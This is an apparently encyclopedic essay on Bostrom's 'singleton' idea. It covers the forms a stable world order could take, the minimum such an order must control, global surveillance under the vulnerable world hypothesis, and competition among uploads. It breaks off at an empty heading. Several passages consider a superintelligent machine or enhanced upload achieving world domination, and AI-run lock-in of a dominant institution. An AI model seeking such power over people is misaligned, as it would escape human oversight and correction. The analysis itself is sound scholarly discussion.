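# Singleton constitutions: the forms a stable global order could take

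## What a singleton is and what its constitution does

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which nobody inside or outside can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The idea belongs to political philosophy and the study of humanity's long-term future. It is abstract enough that a world parliament, a tyrant, a machine, or a moral code that everyone has reason to follow could each be a singleton.

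The first serious use of the concept was in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where Bostrom (2004) argued that only a singleton could stop long-run competition from eliminating the kinds of life we value. His short paper on the concept itself, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, printed in 2006), names two powers that the top agency would have. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

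An order can have the power to defeat any challenger without the power to govern, or the power to govern without the power to defeat any challenger. For example, a body might collect every tax on Earth but fall to the next well-armed rebellion. Someone whose arsenal could destroy every challenger would still have very little power to govern if they had no means of settling who owns what.

### Wider than world government

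The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Two early proposals for such an authority envisioned an institution with offices and officers. In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted a universal monarch, arguing that two equal rulers in dispute need a third party with jurisdiction over both. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre wanted the princes of Europe to form an irrevocable alliance, with a congress to judge their quarrels and a joint war against any member who defied it.

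A widely shared moral code could be a singleton, even without formal institutions. Some world governments, however, would not be singletons. Kant worried that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a global despotism would end in anarchy. A world government in that state would still formally exist, but it would not be a singleton because it could not defeat a challenger.

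According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. He wants a single word for such varied structures because he thinks intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it.

A singleton can contain a diverse society. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many independent agents with their own goals, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could set the singleton's goals. Pablo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on singletons, uses a looser definition that requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". This definition fits the stranger examples well but omits the power to prevent threats,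 so a world could meet it for a century and still be unable to stop the first serious defector.

### The forms on Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2004 paper lists five forms a singleton could take: a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligence (a machine intellect far more capable than humans in practically every field) with overwhelming power, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code that is spread throughout society and provides for its own stability and enforcement.

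The later paper keeps four of these examples and omits the alliance without explanation. It also adds two others. One is the "transcending upload", Bostrom's term for a biological mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, and that then achieves world domination. For most purposes it is similar to the superintelligent machine, though it began as a person.

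The other addition is convergence on shared values, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same goals. Bostrom counts the common values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. Because everyone already wants the same things, convergence doesn't need the incentives that the moral code relies on. Followers of the code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so outsiders gain by joining, provided that monitoring and enforcement are feasible.

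Convergence fits the definition less well than any other form. If all parties share the same goals, no one mounts a challenge, and the power to prevent threats is never used. Bostrom does not discuss whether such an order could stop a threat if one arose. That probably depends on what the converged population would do about the first person to change his mind. It has the power to prevent threats if it would notice and respond, but otherwise it looks more like an order that has been lucky than a singleton.

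A singleton need not be benevolent. Bostrom calls his machines "benevolent" in one paper and "friendly" in the other, but a hostile machine that nobody could resist would also be a singleton.

### Borderline cases

The United Nations (UN) is the nearest thing to a world authority, and on paper it has more of the first power than people tend to assume. In its Charter, all members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, a fifteen-member body for peace and security that may order blockades and other military action. But a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members, so China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block any measure against themselves, including expulsion, which requires the Council's recommendation. The troops also belong to the members, who supply them under agreements that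 each state negotiates and ratifies.

The second power is weaker still. The Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures. Its funding is also far from taxation. Members pay shares of a common budget, and a state two full years behind on its payments loses its vote in the General Assembly. The United Nations describes itself in its visitors' booklet as "not a world government", with no army and no taxes, and it is not a singleton by Bostrom's test either. It would come much closer if the five permanent members bound themselves to a permanent alliance and could jointly overpower everyone else. The singleton would then be their alliance, which would meet in the Security Council.

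A dominant state is not a singleton while a rival can still defend its independence or catch up, because there is still more than one decision-making agency at the top, however unequal they are. Bostrom describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could become a singleton by using that lead to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its own security depends. Because the change is in what rivals could do if they tried, it might happen without a treaty, a surrender or any other outward sign.

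Bostrom says that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. But many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. So the "world" in "world order" means everything close enough to interfere. An Earth government could therefore stop being a singleton, without any change in its own laws or strength, if a colony on Mars became independent.

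### Two meanings of "constitution"

The word "constitution" has two senses in the 2004 paper. Bostrom writes that there are "many possible singleton constitutions", meaning kinds of structure, such as a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine. A few lines later he writes that a singleton could intervene "to protect its constitution", and there he means the basic rules of a particular order. "Form" is a better word for the first sense, which leaves "constitution" for the second.

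A constitution in this sense settles who decides, what the singleton enforces, and how the rules may change. It may be unwritten. Two world dictatorships have the same form but may have quite different constitutions, if one passes power to the ruler's eldest child and the other to a general picked by the council. A democracy and an alliance differ in form but may enforce the same weapons ban.

The first power in the definition protects the agency's existence and supremacy, which is not quite the same as protecting its constitution. If a faction inside a world government seizes the top offices and discards the rules, the world may remain a singleton even though the constitution is gone. Bostrom's 2004 account of stability sets a higher standard. A singleton that is sure to last must have no external competitors and must regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution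 can arise. The second condition is much more demanding because it covers everything the inhabitants might someday do or become.

### Why build one, and why not

Bostrom gives four coordination problems that a world of many independent top-level agencies may be unable to solve. The first is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows and which future weapons could make fatal to the species. The second is a race to colonise space, in which the competitors use up resources that all could have shared; the economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome if there is no singleton. The third is extreme inequality, in which one state, group or person gains a decisive technology and uses it to harm or dispossess everybody else. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then form a singleton, but argues that one created beforehand could have divided the benefits more fairly.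 The fourth is evolutionary competition that has terrible results.

An old reply to arguments of this kind comes from Thomas Hobbes. He thought that individuals without a sovereign live so miserably that they have reason to accept one, but he did not extend this reasoning to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, he held that states in conflict still protect their subjects' livelihoods, so there is less misery, and that leagues between states can be useful while they last. Bostrom's first problem challenges the premise that states can provide this protection, because no state can protect anyone's livelihood from a weapon that ends civilisation. The strength of the case for a singleton over ordinary treaties therefore depends on how destructive one expects future technology to be and on whether treaties could contain it.

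A singleton could, however, turn out badly. Bostrom notes that states go bad too, but when a singleton does, a whole civilisation goes with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its neighbours, or they may invade it. Its people can leave, inventions from elsewhere reach it, and the sight of happier countries encourages reformers. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of these corrections would operate. The 2004 paper ends on the same worry, that an oppressive regime could become "global and permanent".

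Bostrom suggests that a good singleton maintain different societies within itself as a safeguard. This seems to help least when it matters most, under a bad singleton, which could abolish this variety. A singleton that is already good may well preserve it anyway. The constitution would need to include the safeguard from the start and prevent later rulers from removing it.

Bostrom also names two lesser drawbacks. Some singletons would add another layer of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force, when others can fight back, might itself be a catastrophe. Rousseau had made a similar point about Saint-Pierre's federation. He thought only a revolution could establish it, and that this might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Bostrom notes that trying to *prevent* a singleton could also be costly and risky.

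### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is a historical trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expects technology (surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications, artificial intelligence) to help a singleton form. A catastrophe might help too by showing the harm of disunity, as the two world wars did before the League of Nations and the UN were founded. But he notes that cryptography could hinder singletons that rely on strong central control, and that people might see the dangers and resist.

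The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the United Nations, its membership grew from 51 states in 1945 to 193, and more than seventy colonial territories became independent between 1945 and 1994. Empires broke up while international organisations multiplied, so whether the world became more integrated in this period depends on what one measures. Even a consistent trend towards fewer and larger units would not show that the number must reach one. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because the word "eventually" sets no date by which it would have failed.

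Some writers use "singleton hypothesis" for a narrower claim. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a critique, treats it as a thesis about artificial general intelligence. The first assumption it identifies is that such a system could redesign itself and scale up its own hardware until it far surpassed human civilisation. Rejecting that assumption removes one route to a singleton but does not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, because a singleton could still arise through an alliance, a world state or a moral code.

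### How much a singleton has to do

Both of Bostrom's papers allow for a singleton that does very little. In the earlier one, he says it could be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. In the later one, he imagines a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable from day to day and merely enforces certain background conditions, such as basic security. A minimalist singleton, then, does little beyond what protecting its constitution requires. Bostrom doesn't say how to measure this, and "little" could mean at least three different things.

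Scope is how much conduct the rules govern. It is narrow if a singleton's only law forbids private armies, and wide if the singleton also sets wages and family size.

Monitoring is how much the singleton must observe to detect threats. Satellites can spot a tank division, but finding an engineered virus could require inspecting every small laboratory in the world.

Reserve power is the capacity to intervene that a singleton holds but need not use. A fleet that could defeat all others remains reserve power even if it stays in harbour for a hundred years.

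A singleton with few rules can still hold great power and watch its inhabitants closely. Bostrom's hidden machine has a narrow scope, so its inhabitants would seldom run into a rule. But it may still watch them closely, and to be a singleton at all it must be able to defeat anything they could build. Bostrom similarly argued in 2004 that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experiment, because it can step in later if something turns malignant. This freedom depends on the singleton holding a large reserve power and watching closely enough to know when to intervene.

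## The least a singleton must control

To prevent every threat to its supremacy, a singleton must control some activities. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list three for what they call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, and leaving its domain to settle empty parts of space. They admit that guessing the minimum is more speculative than showing that control is possible at all.

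A singleton's second power is control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A minimalist singleton needs to use this power only to fund its inspectors and forces and to settle land disputes. It must have the final say when two communities claim the same land, since they might otherwise arm themselves to settle the matter.

The list leaves out coups by a government's own officers, a very common way for governments to lose their constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can omit them because they assume that loyal AI systems do all the work the institution depends on. A singleton that relies on human soldiers and officials also has to keep them from seizing power, so most forms need more than the three prohibitions.

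### Weapons, rivals and departures

A singleton that protects only itself can have a narrow rule against weapons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a dominant institution to keep copies of everything it needs all over the world, so that only worldwide destruction could end it. It could survive a bomb that levelled a city, so a ban on such bombs would protect the inhabitants more than the constitution. How broad the rule must be depends on the constitution. A dictator in a deep bunker could keep his basic rules after losing much of the population, but a democracy needs voters to hold elections, so its rule would also have to cover weapons that could kill that many people.

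How much monitoring the rule needs depends on the weapon's ingredients. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a fairly small number of reactors and enrichment plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settles the details of its inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on superintelligence, cites this arrangement to explain why its own numerical thresholds might not appear in a final treaty. A singleton would also need enough force to close a plant that refused inspection. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tried to break out of a ban.

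It is harder to tell whether a singleton must control computer attacks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call them their main uncertainty about weapons, because some hacks might cause worldwide damage if power is centralised but much less if it is dispersed. If so, a singleton would create part of the danger itself by centralising power.

A rival of similar strength should be easier to spot. Suppose a singleton's forces are ten times as strong as those of the next strongest group and stay the same size, while the group doubles its strength every five years. The group needs between sixteen and seventeen years to draw level, and an inspector who visits every third year will notice the build-up before then. If the singleton is only twice as strong, the group needs five years. A large margin of strength can therefore replace close monitoring, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution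 with a very wide margin could detect such a build-up without much surveillance.

This works for armies and economies, which grow at a visible rate. If a rival could gain a decisive lead suddenly, the rule must also cover the steps that lead up to it. Proposals to ban superintelligence show how early in development such controls can start, though they aim to avert catastrophe, not to protect a singleton. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without risking catastrophe. *Article I* of its annotated draft treaty would ban both superintelligence and activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. Where some AI work remained acceptable under international supervision,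 only parties to the treaty could do it or own the chips, which would in effect create a licensing system for the industry.

An essay in Persuasion suggests using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who try to build superintelligence anyway. These tools make building a rival power more expensive, but a singleton must be able to prevent it even when the builder will spend any amount.

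The rule against departures only has to stop people from founding a settlement that the singleton cannot control and that could one day threaten it, so it can still allow space travel. The dangerous settlements are those too far away to govern but near enough for the colonists' descendants to return with a fleet. Colonists who travel beyond any possibility of contact are harmless to the singleton. Monitoring is fairly easy while launches need large rockets, which nobody can hide. The reserve power is more demanding, because the singleton must be able to stop a ship before it gets away or overtake it afterwards.

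This rule might also be temporary. Bostrom suggested in 2004 that a singleton could postpone widespread colonisation until it had the technology to keep its colonies loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think unauthorised travel would probably stop being dangerous once the institution controlled all the resources within reach. Until then, the singleton must stop its inhabitants from leaving for good, which even very restrictive states have sometimes allowed.

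Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think a dominant institution probably would not have to control ideas, because the population can believe what it likes as long as the enforcers stay loyal. They allow two exceptions. Certain arguments might change the enforcers' own goals, or an idea might lead to a technology that undermines the institution. They consider the first unlikely for well-designed machines, but human soldiers have often changed sides because somebody persuaded them to. A singleton with a human army therefore has more reason to control ideas than one with a machine army, and it will find it harder to keep its scope narrow.

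### Waiting before it intervenes

Bostrom argued in the 2004 paper that a singleton can permit novelty and experiment because it "would retain the capacity to intervene at a later stage". He was writing mainly about slow changes in what kinds of agents flourish, which a singleton could watch for generations before intervening, for example by adjusting a tax. Whether the argument extends to other threats depends on how fast they develop.

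Once a dangerous development starts, the singleton has a limited time in which it can still stop it. Late intervention works only if the time the singleton takes to notice the development, plus the time it takes to act, is shorter than that limit. If a private army needs ten years to become dangerous, the singleton can take five years to notice it and two to respond. An engineered virus that spreads around the world in three weeks leaves almost no time after its release, so the singleton has to find it in the laboratory.

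Dangerous knowledge is even harder to control than armies, because a singleton cannot make everyone forget it. Bostrom writes in the 2019 paper, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. That might leave hours or days to respond.

A singleton can satisfy the inequality in three ways. It can reduce *d* by monitoring more closely, reduce *r* by keeping more reserve power ready everywhere, or increase *T* by widening its scope to forbid earlier steps, so that a plotter who breaks the rules is still far from success. It can keep monitoring, reserve power and scope all small only if every serious threat is slow or easy to see. If some threats are fast, a singleton that permits experiments must also have inspections or ready forces, and probably both.

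Bostrom's idea of intervening only when necessary resembles "conditional stabilization", one of the aims for long-term AI policy in the later *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. A reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, explains conditional stabilization as the ability to establish a singleton or a regime of intensive global surveillance if the need arises. Bostrom's 2019 paper makes a similar suggestion for surveillance alone, that societies build the system in advance and run it well below its full capacity.

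Under this plan, the singleton holds monitoring in reserve. The cameras exist, but most are off. A camera that is off cannot detect the threat that would justify turning it on, so the singleton needs some other warning, such as a published discovery or a first attack. A small group that makes its own discovery and keeps it secret would give no warning, so a standby system would offer no protection against it.

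### A singleton that limits itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a singleton that strictly limits its own use of power, perhaps only ensuring that everyone respects certain international rules set by a treaty, or certain libertarian principles. Under the treaty version, states would continue to exist and might treat their own citizens badly, provided they kept the agreed rules towards one another. The libertarian version would protect individuals even from their own governments, so it would reach further into every country but do less for anyone who wanted public services.

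In both cases the limits are promises by an agency that nobody can overpower. No outside power can correct a singleton, so its restraint has to come from what its rulers want, or from a division of power inside the top agency that no one part can undo.

Strict libertarian principles also seem to conflict with the definition of a singleton. If a billionaire buys weapons factories from willing sellers, hires willing guards and attacks nobody, she has violated no one's rights. But a singleton that let her continue could lose its supremacy, so it needs a justification for restraining people before they do any harm. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the fullest libertarian account of when a state may do that.

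Nozick, an American philosopher, defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing more. He derives it from a world with no state, where people hire protection agencies and one agency, or a federation of them, comes to dominate each territory. Some independents still prefer to punish wrongs themselves. The dominant agency forbids them to use unreliable methods on its clients, who might be innocent, and only it has the power to enforce this ban. It then owes the independents compensation, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The agency now protects everyone in the territory and permits no rival enforcer, so Nozick counts it as a state.

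The dominant agency resembles a small singleton. It claims no special right to rule, and its monopoly comes from its strength. A libertarian can also use the argument to justify bans on conduct that is merely risky. Nozick's example is an epileptic who would drive safely on most days. Others may forbid him to drive because he might hurt someone, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, a libertarian singleton could forbid the billionaire to keep her private army and compensate her for any disadvantage.

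Under this principle, the state's purpose remains minimal, but its rules, inspections and payments grow with the danger. If millions of people could each build a weapon that kills a city, the state could forbid all of them to own the parts, but it would have to compensate those the ban seriously disadvantaged. Nozick even considers confining people predicted to be dangerous, and suggests that the public might have to provide them with a pleasant guarded area with resort hotels.

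The last part of the book describes a "framework for utopia". People set up whatever kinds of communities they like, including very strict ones, and anyone may leave for another that will accept them. A central authority stops communities from invading their neighbours and enforces the right to leave. A minimalist singleton with a narrow scope might look much like this, and it would contain the variety of societies that Bostrom recommends as a safeguard.

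The framework relies on people being able to leave to keep each community tolerable. Under a singleton, people could still move between communities, but they could not found one outside the central authority's reach, so the ability to leave would restrain every government except the central authority. The authority would also have to know when a community was arming so that it could protect the others from invasion. If a decisive weapon could fit in a kitchen, it would have to monitor the inside of homes, including those of people who joined a community to be left alone.

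### How technology raises the minimum

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* examines what happens if such a weapon is possible. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In the main thought experiment, "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He could try to keep it secret, but to persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have to tell them why. A government could close every physics department, but the banned students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but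 people would accept this only after several cities had burned. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives without glass or electricity, under constant police raids and networks of paid informers. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any more.

A singleton that already governed this world would face the same problem. Its inspectors at the enrichment plants would find nothing wrong, and its fleet, however large, would have no target. Even if its constitution and people were the same as in our world, the minimum it must control would be higher, solely because of a physical fact about glass and metal.

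Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

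Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and a singleton needs very different amounts of control to deal with them. In "safe first strike", a technology gives great powers strong reasons to attack before their rivals do. A singleton already has the remedy, effective global governance, because by definition no independent powers remain at the top. In "worse global warming", the climate is far more sensitive to emissions than ours, and billions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Here a singleton needs wider rules that cover ordinary economic life, but it doesn't need to watch everyone, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and it can hold polluters to account afterwards.

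Bostrom also describes a technology with a hidden flaw that could lead even well-coordinated people to destroy everything by accident. A singleton offers no special protection against this and might do worse if its officials were more careless than the rivals they replaced.

In the "easy nukes" scenario, a singleton would have to rely almost entirely on monitoring. Penalties would not help much, because Bostrom assumes an "apocalyptic residual", a small fraction of people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it. Education or moral improvement would also do little. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. This estimate holds if the number required is equally likely to fall in each power of ten across a range three to six powers wide. Halving the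 group reduces its size by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is between a twentieth and a tenth of that range.

That leaves preventive policing, by which Bostrom means the capacity to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways people could use such a system.

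Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year. For the 2019 population, the total would be nearly US$1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 per cent of world GDP after adjusting for price differences between countries and a little over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. The US$140 is an assumption about future prices. Bostrom thinks that at that price the system might pay for itself through savings on police, courts and prisons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider more thorough monitoring, in which an AI of human ability watches each person constantly. They estimate that renting enough computing power cost around $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 per person per year. That is more than six hundred times Bostrom's figure, but they expect the price to fall a long way.

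The scope of this system could remain tiny. Bostrom stresses that the argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A singleton might have a single law, against mass murder, and enforce it by making everyone wear a camera around their neck. Few people living under such surveillance would call this order minimal, even though its scope would be among the narrowest imaginable.

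More targeted measures would avoid the need to film most people. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed a synthesis machine at home, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Bostrom recommends such steps as a sensible start. However, they require wider rules than camera surveillance would, because they forbid or license activities that are usually harmless. They also protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen.

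### Abuse and error

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks in most of the paper because he considers them well known, but he does list several. He doesn't judge whether the gains outweigh them. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity, and everyone might become more guarded and conventional if they thought their words were being recorded. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. He also quotes Julian Sanchez, who warns that even if officials activated home cameras only with a warrant and used them properly for many years, the system would be hard to dismantle if worse people came to power.

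His main response to the risk of abuse is a design he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision, with faces and names removed where possible. The journalist Kelsey Piper, writing in Vox in 2018, doubted that universal surveillance would end selective enforcement or stop governments from criminalising legitimate conduct. Structured transparency could help with the first problem, since several parties would see whom the officers chose to pursue. It would not help with the second, because even an honest system would enforce bad laws.

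The design also depends on the parties staying independent. Under a singleton they could expect no help from abroad, and rulers who controlled the cameras would have a considerable advantage over anyone who tried to withhold permission. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable by letting it prevent internal challenges.

Errors would be numerous even if nobody abused the system. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. A test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in ten thousand would flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up innocent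 people at that ratio. He mentions milder responses, such as barring suspects from dangerous materials or making only them wear the tags. He also imagines showing an anonymous video of suspicious behaviour to a hundred random citizens, and alerting the authorities only if at least ten thought it deserved investigation. The milder responses reduce the harm of each mistake, and the citizens' vote might reduce the number of mistakes, but a system that must never miss a plotter will still have to act on weak evidence.

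Bostrom's last reply is that a surveillance system built carefully in a calm period might lower the risk of totalitarianism, if it forestalled a cruder system that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. That is possible, but the argument depends on predicting that the crisis will come and that the earlier system will still be in decent hands when it does. He adds that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting to gain a general ability to prevent mass destruction. Anyone who thinks easy nukes are unlikely has much less reason to accept that tradeoff. In a world without them, a singleton could preserve its constitution with a few hundred inspectors at the right factories.

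## Competition inside the singleton

A group that breaks no law but grows faster than everyone else might in time own most of the world, and it could then rewrite the constitution or ignore it. Weapons inspectors would do nothing to prevent this. In his 2004 argument for a singleton, Bostrom feared that slow competition of this kind could remove everything we value without a war or other sudden disaster.

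### How competition could eliminate what we value

Bostrom argues against the "Panglossian view" that evolution, having produced minds, language and reason, will probably go on improving life. He replies that past progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before anyone could think about its origins, the thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success. And even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the traits that helped creatures spread in the past may not help them in the future.

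Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to upload their minds into computers, and the uploads copy themselves and compete for work. To save effort, they hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. More efficient rivals gradually displace the uploads who insist on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on repetitive labour, because anyone who stops for jokes, love, art or friendship falls behind. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and these interests "eudaemonic".

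Bostrom thinks our present habits, including our evolved enjoyment of such things, are a poor guide to what will stay useful, because natural selection has not caught up with modern life. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but few men want that. Over many generations, selection would favour people who want many children, or cultures that encourage large families. Women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, had nine children on average. Uploading could speed up this change greatly, since a copy starts as an adult and the population might double within days. Even colonists who spread in every direction at the speed of light could not gather resources at that pace, so average income would fall close to subsistence.

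Another hope is that art and humour will survive as display. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and poetry or dancing may similarly show that someone has a good mind. Bostrom doubts that this will protect them. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to copy themselves. Some human displays also have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth. His strongest objection is that an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities using fewer resources than it takes to learn to dance. That depends on how reliable such audits would be, which nobody knows.

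Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to expect either scenario or to rule it out, and he asks what could prevent them if competition leads to them by default.

### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom doubts that purely expansionist agents could be stopped from ever arising. Random mutation would be easy to prevent, because error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect. But new types of agent can also appear when uploads combine modules in new ways, enhance their abilities, or grow up and learn. Bostrom thinks that preventing all of this might require a completely static society, with no experiments on oneself and no social change. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He keeps prevention as a supplement for specific dangers,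 such as a law against building powerful AI hostile to human values.

The alternative, which Bostrom calls modifying the fitness function, is to change the conditions of success. Every society already does this to some extent, since its laws and customs help determine which kinds of people and organisations flourish. A singleton could ban outsourcing, but many jobs would then be done less efficiently. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. People would then outsource only where the gain was largest, and the singleton could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. It could also restrict what other kinds of agents may own.

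He doesn't want to get rid of every agent that lacks the qualities we value. Property-owning robots without feelings might take a growing share of the world's resources and still leave everyone else with more, if they increased the total enough.

An example with invented figures shows what such a tax would have to counteract. Suppose a group devoted to its own expansion starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources and grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent, with growth compounding continuously. The ratio of the group's resources to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1 per cent a year, so after *t* years it is *e*^(0.01*t*)/99. The group holds half of all resources when this ratio reaches one, after 100 × ln 99, or about 460, years. After another 460 years, it holds 99 per cent.

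Nobody else has become poorer. After the first 460 years, the rest of the world is almost 10,000 times as rich as at the start. Bostrom would still call the later outcome a disaster if the faster-growing group were not eudaemonic, because nearly all the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would serve some other purpose. He also doubts that the slower-growing group could protect its property for ever against one so powerful.

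A tax that takes one third of the group's growth lowers its growth rate to 2 per cent and stops the shift. If the singleton gives the revenue to everyone else and they invest it, a lower tax rate is enough, because the transfer also speeds up their growth. The required tax rate is one third multiplied by everyone else's share of resources. That is 33 per cent, barely below one third, when the group holds 1 per cent of resources, and about 17 per cent when it holds half. A singleton that waits until then can set a lower rate, but it must collect about 25 times as large a fraction of the world's resources each year, from a group as rich as everyone else combined.

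At these speeds there is plenty of time. A property census once a century would show the group's share rising from 1 per cent to 2.7, 6.9 and then 17 per cent. Uploads might leave almost no time. If the group doubled in size relative to everyone else every day, it would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in less than a week.

The assumption of constant growth rates may also be too optimistic. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cites an argument that if an economy's growth rate keeps rising, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade would gain an ever larger share of world output. In such an economy, a singleton would have to act well before any group approached half.

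### Why not leave it to the market?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough to sustain eudaemonic lives. The argument for the market is that people who value such lives could spend their own money on living them, just as they take holidays without a government taxing investment to make sure they do.

Property rights may fail because powerful agents with no interest in eudaemonic life could rob the others, in a coup or through many small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Robbery might go in both directions, but he expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owns, so fast-growing agents could still take everything unclaimed.

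Values may also change. Over very long periods, some eudaemonic agents or their descendants would come to care only about expansion, and the eudaemonic population would shrink unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction. If 1 per cent of each generation changed and none changed back, only half would still be eudaemonic after 69 generations.

The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, so everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future. Each knows that one contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. Eudaemonic life then disappears, even though they would all have preferred to save it through a common fund.

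Not all of this requires a singleton. A national government can protect property and pay for public goods at home, and changing values might be just as much of a problem for a singleton, because the officials who set its taxes could change too. The best case for a worldwide authority is unclaimed resources, since no national government can decide who takes an empty star system.

### Why a local power would lose

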